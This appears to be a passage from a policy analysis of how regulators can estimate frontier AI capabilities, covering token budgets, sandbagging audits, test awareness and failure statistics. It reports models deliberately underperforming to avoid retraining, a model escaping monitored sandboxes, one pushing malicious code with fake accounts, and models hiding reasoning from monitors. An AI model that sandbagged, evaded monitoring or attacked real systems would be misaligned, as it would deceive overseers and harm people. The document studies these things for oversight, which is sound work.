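McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They let the models run for a long time and recorded how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded. One long run thus gives the result for every smaller budget too. Outside hacking, raising the budget from the level that published tests typically use had these effects:

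| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

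The mathematics figure is imprecise because the test had only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points. The gains in software look small mainly because typical budgets there are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The medical benchmark's typical budget is tiny, yet raising it more than 600-fold produced almost no gain.

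On AISI's hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores are too low. A tight limit also hides the most serious abilities first, because longer tasks need more tokens. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

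AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without it, the newest models succeed too often for the time estimate to work. A low limit is fine for comparing models, but an official who used the resulting figure to judge what an attacker could do would badly underestimate the attacker.

More tokens don't always help. When METR raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the preliminary result barely changed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but brought no meaningful improvement when models had to investigate attacks as defenders. AISI thinks gains are strongest where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes. Hacking suits this unusually well because an attempted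 break-in has a clear outcome.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try more than once. The chance of at least one success is calculated the same way as for the 1,000 teams earlier. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

This calculation is right for a single program that the model has a 5% chance of breaking into on each attempt. The result can be far too high if 5% is the model's average over 100 programs. The model might always break into the same 5 and never into the other 95, in which case its success rate is still 5% after ten attempts at each program. Or it might have a 50% chance per attempt on 10 programs and no chance on the rest, in which case ten attempts at each raise its success rate to almost 10%.

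Real models fall somewhere between these cases. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The fine-tuned model in *Cyber-Zero* had a 7.7% success rate with one attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate with two would be 14.8%, but it was actually 9.6%. An examiner who wants to know how much repeated attempts will help therefore has to run each task several times and keep the results for each task, not just the average.

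Attempts can also affect one another, since a company that notices the first break-in attempt may block the next nine. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching public source code for flaws, but might deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

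Attackers benefit from being able to learn from failed attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers to Humanity's Last Exam within the same run, which raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right. The researchers counted a question as solved if any answer was correct, so even the smaller gain assumes that somebody can pick out the correct one. That assumption is generous for an exam question but fair for a break-in, because the attacker can see whether it worked.

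### How predictable the gap is

How much a score can rise depends on why the model failed. Removing refusals sharply raised gpt-oss's score on questions it had refused, but not on hacking challenges it had always been willing to attempt. Logs of failed runs are therefore some of the best evidence of how much higher a score could go. In McFadyen and colleagues' no-feedback runs, about a third of those on TerminalBench ended because the model ran out of tokens, and more tokens might well have helped. On FrontierMath only 6% ended that way. The others stopped because the model kept giving the same answer, so an even larger token budget would probably not have helped.

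Predicting an actual number is much harder. If scores rise steadily with each doubling, an examiner can test at 2, 4 and 8 million tokens and extend the line to 50 million, but the line has to flatten somewhere, and that point differs between models and between tasks. AISI lists how to predict the results of large runs from small ones as an open question. A gap measured on last year's model is also a poor guide to this year's, because newer models tend to gain more from a single long run and less from many separate ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse when the researchers split the same amount of computing into ten shorter attempts.

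There is little systematic evidence on how long after release new gains appear, because these studies compare set-ups at one time and do not follow a single model for years. Some gains are available on the first day to anyone willing to pay for more tokens, but may not become known for months. AISI published its March 2026 results about four months after the release of the newest models it had tested. Because the model itself sometimes changes, a ruling also has to identify the exact version it covers. In May 2026, AISI reported that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

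Falling computing prices also widen the gap, because the programmers' $100,000 then buys more computing. In AISI's illustration, each halving of the price would add another 5.4 points.

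## When the model or its developer holds back in a test

The previous section assumed that the model was trying. Suppose instead that the model that broke into 20 of the 100 programs could have broken into 60 with the examiner's own tools, but held back. A bigger token budget may not help, because a model can fail on purpose with 50 million tokens as easily as with 2 million.

### Who lowered the score

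The model may choose to underperform, for example after reading that a high score will lead its developer to retrain it. The developer may have trained or instructed it to do badly, or may have tested it half-heartedly, with few tokens and no tools. A third party may also have tampered with it, such as a contractor who slipped something into the training data. All of these can produce the same score of 20, so telling them apart depends mostly on evidence other than the score.

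To check whether the model itself is choosing to hold back, an examiner can keep the questions the same and change the stated consequences. If the score drops only when the model is told that a high score brings restrictions, and the training records show no attempt to produce that result, the model's own tendencies are the likely cause. Its written reasoning may even show that it scored low to avoid the restrictions.

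Signs of the developer's involvement would be in the training data, staff messages and any hidden instructions that the developer puts before the user's request. The examiner can rerun the test without those instructions and test copies of the model saved during training. If the hacking score climbed to 60 and then fell to 20 in the final week while the other scores held steady, the developer should have to explain the drop. The explanation may be innocent, since developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous material.

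Half-hearted testing is called under-elicitation if the developer was careless and sandbagging if it wanted a low score. The test log looks the same in both cases, so it helps to compare the test with how the same company tests the abilities it advertises. If a firm gives its model ten attempts and a full set of tools on a coding benchmark, but one attempt and no tools on the hacking test, it will have difficulty arguing that the difference was an oversight.

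To check for tampering, the examiner can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with the developer's own record. This detects changes made to the model after training, but not poisoned training data. If someone else poisoned the data, the fingerprints would still match and the developer would look responsible.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can cause hidden underperformance by mistake. A shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only stop the model from showing it. Training a model not to refuse may remove its open refusals but leave cases where it quietly underperforms.

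An official can rule on the model's capability without establishing who or what caused the low score. If a professional team would get 60 break-ins out of the model, it crosses a threshold of 50, even though the test recorded only 20. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes intention in its definition of sandbagging. That is sensible for studying deception, but an official who adopted the definition would have to prove that the model meant to underperform before correcting its score.

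Taylor and colleagues used a test that a statute could adopt more easily. In their experiment, a model counted as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when its input contained a password. The difference had to be replicable and statistically significant, and the password could not contain any help with the task. The test did not require anyone to establish the model's intent. Intent matters later, when the official decides whether to punish anyone and how far to trust the rest of the developer's evidence.

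### The first experiments

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models can sandbag selectively. When they instructed leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, the models' scores fell on those questions but held up on general ones.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, showed later that year that a model could underperform without being told to. The researchers gave models a long-term goal of advancing mathematics and a set of multiplication questions. They also planted a document for the models to find, which said the developer would remove their mathematical knowledge if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document said a *low* score would lead to the removal.

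Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models, which perform badly unless the input contains a password. The experimenters have the password, so they know what the model can do and can check whether an examiner without it would find out. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden performance. However, an examiner could not tell from these results whether an unfamiliar model had any hidden performance to recover.

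### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind test in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team trained two models to imitate a weaker model unless a trigger was present. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, and the other, Oak, only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

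The remaining three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives, so the habit did not show whether either was honest. Maple switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded to look larger.

The tests covered reasoning, coding, hacking, noughts and crosses, and graduate-level science. The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also train them. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be honest. To win, it had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%, and the referee had to find its evidence clear.

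In the first phase the team classified one model out of five correctly. It rightly accused Oak of holding back, but it also gave all three honest models a probability above 90% of doing so, and it wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." The rules rewarded confidence, so the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. With training allowed, it classified two out of five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average. It caught Cedar and narrowly cleared Maple, at 49%, but it also cleared Oak, which it had classified correctly before.

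The researchers studied ten methods, some of them only after the game, when they already knew the answers:

| Method | What it involves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Reading test logs, by hand and with AI tools, for suspicious mistakes | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Prompting | Rerunning tests with other instructions to see if scores jump | Honest models often gained as much as sandbaggers |
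| User personas | Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, in case it reveals something | No use |
| Deception probes | Checking internal activity for signs of dishonesty | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak, with false positives |
| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | The same, trained on examples of sandbagging | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing (after the game) | Adding noise to the weights to disrupt the underperformance | Unreliable |
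| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Splitting internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suggestive features, but no clear verdict |
| Training on the same test | Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration | Recovered full performance from both sandbaggers, but some honest models also improved |
| Training on a different test | Fine-tuning on a demonstration of another task | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
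| Anti-refusal training | Training the model to stop refusing requests | No gain |

The black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, failed because Cedar's mistakes were the kind a weaker model really makes. One question listed some furniture and musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked for the number of instruments. Cedar could give the correct answer, 11. When sandbagging, it counted the lines of its own list and answered 8. The real weak model made a similar slip and answered 6, so the 8 gave no grounds for suspicion. Mahran proved that behaviour alone cannot expose an exact imitation of a weaker model. That proof covers the ideal case, and Cedar's imitation was good enough to beat a team of experts with several weeks' worth of working hours.

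The honest models made mistakes that looked deliberate. An AI tool that read Baobab's science answers flagged some impossible arithmetic and called the model's 49.9% accuracy suspiciously close to half. The blue team distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, as small models do. The team had expected stronger models and took ordinary incompetence as evidence that a model was holding back. Prompting misled the team further, because honest models sometimes improved for no apparent reason when it tried sixteen sets of instructions, some of them Bible verses.

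Deception probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and the blue team trained its probes on activity from models told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Only Cedar had clearly high readings across many tests. But double negatives also raised the readings, and a poor choice of baseline made Maple appear to be sandbagging. On Oak, the probes gave no higher reading when the model was sandbagging than when it wasn't. Because so many readings were doubtful, the team didn't trust the clear result for Cedar.

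### One correct example

The most useful result for an official came from training. The blue team fine-tuned the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test. This raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers did so later, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

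Models that were not sandbagging also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. The trusted comparison model gained 10 points on reasoning. Scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100% in most cases, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. Even Oak's 35-point gain on hacking was misleading. The password alone raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the gain was improvement that the red team had never hidden.

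That makes the method better for measuring ability than for detecting sandbagging. An official who wants to know whether the professional team could reach 50 can train the model on a demonstration and use the new score, without deciding whether the old score was deceptive. The team's budget easily covers a single demonstration.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers often can't train the models they examine, and that perfect demonstrations may not exist for messy, open-ended tasks. The demonstrations also have to match the task. Fine-tuning Oak on reasoning or coding examples didn't improve its hacking score, so an official who doesn't think to test an ability won't uncover it by training on something else.

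The main uncertainty is whether the method would work on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than such a model, which might perform well whenever it recognised training and go back to failing elsewhere. It might also fail so consistently that an examiner using reinforcement learning would have no successes to reinforce. On the other hand, it might have to reason in writing about when to fail, which would make it easier to catch than Cedar. The game also had only one blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model, so an agency could not write its scores into a procedure as error rates.

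A dishonest developer could probably do better than the red team, because the rules barred it from training its models to fool the probes. That seems to me the most worrying gap in the experiment, but a developer wouldn't need to fool any probes if the agency accepted black-box tests alone.

### Models that recognise tests

A model has to recognise tests before it can hold back only in them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) analyses the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Its main figure is 43%, the share of transcripts from Anthropic's behaviour audits in which an AI judge, using readings of the model's internal activity, found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%.

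These audits examined the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. The analysis also criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed that behaviour. An official needs this estimate because recognising tests does not distort a model's scores if it tries equally hard in all of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges as a limitation that those capabilities, and the models' awareness of tests, may be greater than the company believes.

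Recognising a test can also make a model do more. AISI (2026) reported that in July, during its own hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them. It frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

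Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to settle such questions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

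In another of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

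Examiners therefore have less reason to expect a real sandbagger to reveal itself in writing than they did when the auditing game took place. They can still measure the effect of test awareness directly by giving the model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once as what looks like ordinary work, and comparing the scores.

### What an official may infer

An examiner may find a sign of sandbagging, such as a probe reading or a sentence in the model's reasoning about keeping its score low. The official could then raise the estimate of the model's ability, draw an adverse inference against the developer, or treat concealment as a separate offence.

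If the examiner has recovered a higher score, the official can simply use it as the new estimate. A sign of sandbagging without a recovered score is harder to use, because it doesn't show how far to raise the estimate. It mainly makes the score of 20 worthless as evidence of inability. The official should then return to the other evidence, such as how similar models perform and how well this one finds flaws for paying customers. Selective sandbagging justifies somewhat more suspicion, because a model that deliberately fails only at hacking probably has some hacking ability to hide.

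False positives limit how much a sign of sandbagging can prove. Suppose 1 model in 20 sandbags, and one demonstration raises the score by 10 points in 90% of sandbagging models and 20% of the others. Among 1,000 models, 45 of the 50 that sandbag would show the gain, and so would 190 of the 950 that don't. About four in five models with the gain would therefore not be sandbagging.

An adverse inference is a court's assumption that evidence a party destroyed or withheld would have hurt that party. American federal courts allow it for lost electronic records only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. By analogy, an official could presume that a model crossed the threshold if its developer deleted test logs, refused access for fine-tuning or trained the model to fail. This presumption would be much less fair if the model held back by itself or an outsider had tampered with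 it, since the developer hid nothing. If the testing was half-hearted, the obvious first step is to order a proper retest. The official would then draw the inference only if the developer refused.

Inferring from signs alone that a model held back would also give developers a reason to remove those signs. Training that stops a model from mentioning a plan to fail may remove the plan or only the mention of it, and the two outcomes look the same in a test.

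A separate offence applies when a developer cheats but the model is below the threshold anyway. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a developer trains a model whose true level is 35 to score 20. The correct ruling is that the model does not cross the threshold, but the developer has still deceived the agency. The offence should cover only what people do and know. Irvin, Pryor, Chang and Wiley, in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*, propose a contractual warranty that the developer has done nothing that "induces, enables or permits" sandbagging. A developer can honestly promise that it has not induced sandbagging, but "permits" might cover building any advanced model.

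### Defeat devices

For decades, vehicle regulators have dealt with products that can detect a test. A defeat device is a part or software that weakens a vehicle's pollution controls in normal use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect a laboratory test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

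Researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment and found that two Volkswagen models had emissions far above the limit, which laboratory tests had missed. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth only after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

Regulation 715/2007 had banned defeat devices in the EU since 2007. It defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses speed, temperature or any other parameter to change how the emission controls operate, if this makes them less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect. The ban has a few exceptions, including one for devices needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the vehicle safe.

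In December 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU applied the definition of a defeat device in case C-693/18, which arose from a French criminal investigation. The software detected the approval test and made the exhaust controls work harder during it. The court held that this was a defeat device even if the controls sometimes worked just as well in normal driving. It also rejected the argument that the software was justified because it prevented the engine from ageing and clogging up, since the exception covers only sudden damage that makes driving dangerous.

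In 2022 the court went further and applied the ban to software that reduced the controls outside a certain temperature range, whether or not it recognised a test. Regulators can therefore treat a car as non-compliant without proving an intention to deceive. Prosecutors do have to prove intention for fraud, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion penalty. AI law could likewise ignore intent when determining a model's capability but require it for a separate offence. The offence might read: "No developer may knowingly train, instruct or configure a model to perform worse in an official evaluation than it would on the same task elsewhere, except through a safeguard that the developer discloses and removes for the examiner." The exception is necessary because developers also deliberately reduce a model's performance when they train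 it to refuse to help criminals.

Since September 2017, the EU has also required new types of car to pass a test on public roads, where traffic and weather vary and software has no fixed pattern to recognise. Portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment, and manufacturers wanted time to adapt, so the rules multiply the laboratory limit by a conformity factor. The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The first factor, 2.1, allowed 168 milligrams on the road. Later factors of 1.43 and 1.1 reduced this to about 114 and then 88.

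The closest equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's test scores with its ordinary work. If it finds flaws for software companies at a rate that would correspond to 60 break-ins on the test, a score of 20 needs explaining. A car pollutes on every journey, so an inspector can measure the harm directly by driving it. But most users never ask a model to attack anyone, and an agency can't have it attack real companies to see whether it would succeed. AISI's July incident shows that even an accidental version of that experiment could be dangerous.

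The conformity factor doesn't transfer either. It works because engineers can measure emissions on the road and estimate the error of their equipment, whereas nobody can measure a model's full capability. It also favours the manufacturer, since it permits higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory, and an allowance for sandbagging would have to favour the public. A single allowance would also suit models poorly when the gap is zero for one and 40 points for another.

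People wrote the software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and whoever wrote it. A model may tend to fail tests without anyone having designed it to, and nobody can find that tendency by reading the weights. Regulators can still refuse to approve the model without identifying anyone responsible, as they can with a car.

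## What a failed test can prove

Even when a model performs at its full ability, no number of failures proves that it cannot do a task. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually fail all of the first 1,000. Failures can support only the weaker claim that the model succeeds less often than some stated rate. That may be enough for an official, because the stated-actor clause already contains a rate, the reference team's 1% chance of success.

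### Counting failures

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats "this model cannot do X" as a one-sided statistical test. The law sets a limit, p<sub>0</sub>, on the model's success rate. An examiner runs n independent trials and counts k successes. The examiner starts by assuming that the model's true rate is p<sub>0</sub> or higher, and rejects that assumption only if it would make k or fewer successes very unlikely, usually with a probability below 5%. At that cutoff, the examiner who rejects it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p<sub>0</sub>.

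The arithmetic is short when every trial fails. A model with success rate p fails once with probability 1 − p, and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the point above which the failures rule out the model's rate:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

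| Failures in a row | Success rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% and above |
| 59 | 5% and above |
| 100 | 3% and above |
| 299 | 1% and above |
| 2,995 | 0.1% and above |

The 95% describes the procedure. An examiner who clears models only after 59 straight failures has less than a one-in-20 chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true success rate is 5%. It doesn't mean that a particular model has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That chance also depends on what the official had reason to believe before the test.

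The usual error bar is useless when a model fails every question. Its width depends on the observed success rate, so ten failures and ten thousand both give 0%, plus or minus 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point this out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and recommend other standard formulas that still work for small tests, which matters because specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions.

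Requiring a model to fail every trial can also prevent an examiner from clearing a harmless model. A single success proves that the model can do the task, but not that it can do it often enough to reach the limit. If the limit is a 5% success rate, a model with a true rate of 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials and so not being cleared. Running 181 trials and allowing up to four successes gives the same protection against wrongly clearing a 5% model, and clears the 1% model 96% of the time. Statisticians call this chance of correctly clearing a model the test's power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

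Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a procedure that needs fewer trials on average. It is based on the standard sequential probability ratio test, in which the examiner checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is clear enough. For the same 5% and 1% models, with a 5% chance of error accepted on each, every failure adds 1 to a running total and every success subtracts 39. The examiner clears the model if the total reaches 72 and declines to clear it if the total reaches −72. A model that never succeeds is therefore cleared after 72 trials, while a model that succeeds twice in the first eight trials is not cleared. The 1% model needs about 110 trials on average instead of 181. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

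Testing for several abilities further increases the number of trials needed. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten unrelated abilities and the examiner accepts a 5% error on each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, divides the 5% by ten. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 straight failures for each ability instead of 299.

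### What counts as a trial

Under the stated-actor clause, one trial is a team's whole $100,000 campaign, which is why testing would cost the $30 million mentioned earlier. Splitting the campaign into smaller trials doesn't lower that cost. Suppose the goal is to break into one well-defended program, and the team can afford 10,000 independent runs at $10 each. The team's overall chance of success is below 1% only if the success rate per run is below about one in a million. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3 million runs, all of them failures, which again cost $30 million. An examiner who relies only on unbroken failures therefore has to spend about 300 times as much as the attacker.

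Kaur warns against saving money by counting every request to the model as a trial, because an expert who sends a hundred requests, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial. Even separate questions may not be independent. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each. The resulting 1,640 answers are not 1,640 independent trials, because failures can cluster on particular prompts. On one of the four prompts where the model did badly, about half of its answers went wrong.

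Questions that resemble one another have the same effect. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar questions in each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree (0 for not at all, 1 for perfectly). With 25 variants of each flaw and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 failures then count as about 88, which rules out rates above roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. The correction is approximate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the error bars on popular benchmarks, and tripling them is equivalent to discarding eight-ninths of the questions.

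Developers rarely publish enough detail for an official to make these corrections. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none that described how the trials were related.

### Sampling error and the elicitation gap

All of this concerns sampling error, the luck of which trials the examiner happened to run. The official needs to know something else:

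reachable rate = measured rate + elicitation gap

More trials make the measured rate more precise but do not narrow the gap. In the running example, the model broke into 20 of 100 programs. If the programs are a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 28%. With 200 break-ins in 1,000 programs, that limit would fall to about 22%, but the gap for the criminal group would still be 40 points.

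If all n trials fail, the upper limit on the reachable rate is about 3/n plus the gap between the reachable rate and the rate under the tested set-up. With a gap of 4 points, 299 failures give a limit of 5%, and 3 million failures give 4.0001%. After the first few hundred trials, nearly all further money should therefore go into better elicitation. The examiner can't estimate the gap from the trials, since they all use the same set-up. If a bug in the scaffold stops the model from running its attacks, every trial fails for that reason, and 299 failures provide no more evidence than one.

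The test tasks also differ from the real danger. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions, as Executive Gov reports. An examiner can use statistics to estimate the second from the first, but not to infer from hacking exercises how a model would perform against a power company's network. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that performance on one kind of task guarantees nothing about performance on another unless some link between them is known. A model could fail every exercise and still succeed against real systems of a type that the exercises leave out.

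Gaps in the tests are most likely to hide a crossing when the model is just past the threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) ranks tests by the level of danger each can reveal, and takes the highest level revealed as the estimate of the model's danger. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a crossing is e<sup>−rd</sup>, where d is the model's distance past the threshold and r is the tests' sensitivity. If r were 0.1 per point, a figure invented for illustration, the tests would miss a model 10 points past the threshold 37% of the time and one 30 points past it 5% of the time.

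### The argument from inability

A developer who says that a model is safe because it failed its tests is making a longer argument than it may seem. Safety engineers would write the argument out as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart examined the assumptions behind such arguments and proposed that developers state and justify them. Applied to a capability determination, the premises are roughly these:

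1. The examiner's list of threats includes every way of using the model to cross the threshold.
2. A model that could carry out one of those threats would also pass the tasks that stand in for it.
3. The examiner got at least as much out of the model as the stated actor could.
4. The model failed the tasks.

The statistics above apply only to the fourth premise. An official who is 90% sure of each of the other three, for unrelated reasons, should be only about 73% sure that all three hold, and running more trials will not raise that figure. The model may still lack the ability even if the argument for that conclusion is bad.

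**Threats covered.** This premise is easier to support for a capability threshold than in a general safety case, because the legislature has already chosen the dangerous ability. The examiner still has to identify the ways to use it. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But the attacks that are easy for people may not be the ones that are easy for a model. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that humans miss.

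Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how this premise can fail. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend), because that would take both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation. Six outside reviewers looked for counterexamples and, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), pointed to two software failures. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release. Both disasters required access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, but no stealth. If a model could cause harm in the same way, a test showing that it is bad at hiding would prove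 little about whether it could cause severe harm.

The best support for this premise is a serious search for omissions by people who want to find one, including government experts who know about secret attack methods. For kinds of attack that nobody can foresee, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. If the model is downloadable, these measures may come too late, as may a reopened ruling.

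**Stand-in tasks must be valid.** An examiner can't let a model attack a real power company, so the model attacks an imitation. Failure is evidence of inability only if the imitation is no harder than the real thing. A hacking exercise may be harder if its designers removed the careless mistakes that real companies make, or if it forbids tricks that a criminal would use. Goemans and colleagues point out that testers who want to release the model have a reason to choose tasks that it fails. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a developer who notices that a stand-in task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. This is the right change, because failing an easier task is stronger evidence of inability.

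Failing an easy task is even stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if no attacker could skip that task. If a model can't recognise a flaw even when the examiner points to the faulty line, it probably can't find the flaw in a million lines of code. Otherwise, the examiner can have novices and professionals attempt both the easy task and a more realistic exercise, and check whether success on one predicts success on the other. The DeepMind reviewers found no such link to real use. They judged that the tests gave "moderate confirmation" that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They also thought the stealth tests overlapped more than a reader would expect from their number.

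The hardest premise to support is that elicitation was adequate, because the examiner has to show that nobody in the actor's position would have done better. The actor may have something the examiner lacks, such as a private database of software flaws. The reasoning may also be circular. If testers believe that a model can't hack, they may stop improving the scaffold after a few failures and then cite those failures as proof. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that leading developers elicit too little from their models and usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

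Goemans and colleagues propose that testers keep improving the instructions, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little gain. Independent reviewers would then read the records of individual runs. This is sensible, but diminishing returns show only that the testers have run out of ideas. GPT-4 Turbo's first testers could have refined their scaffold for weeks without finding the one that later raised its score sharply.

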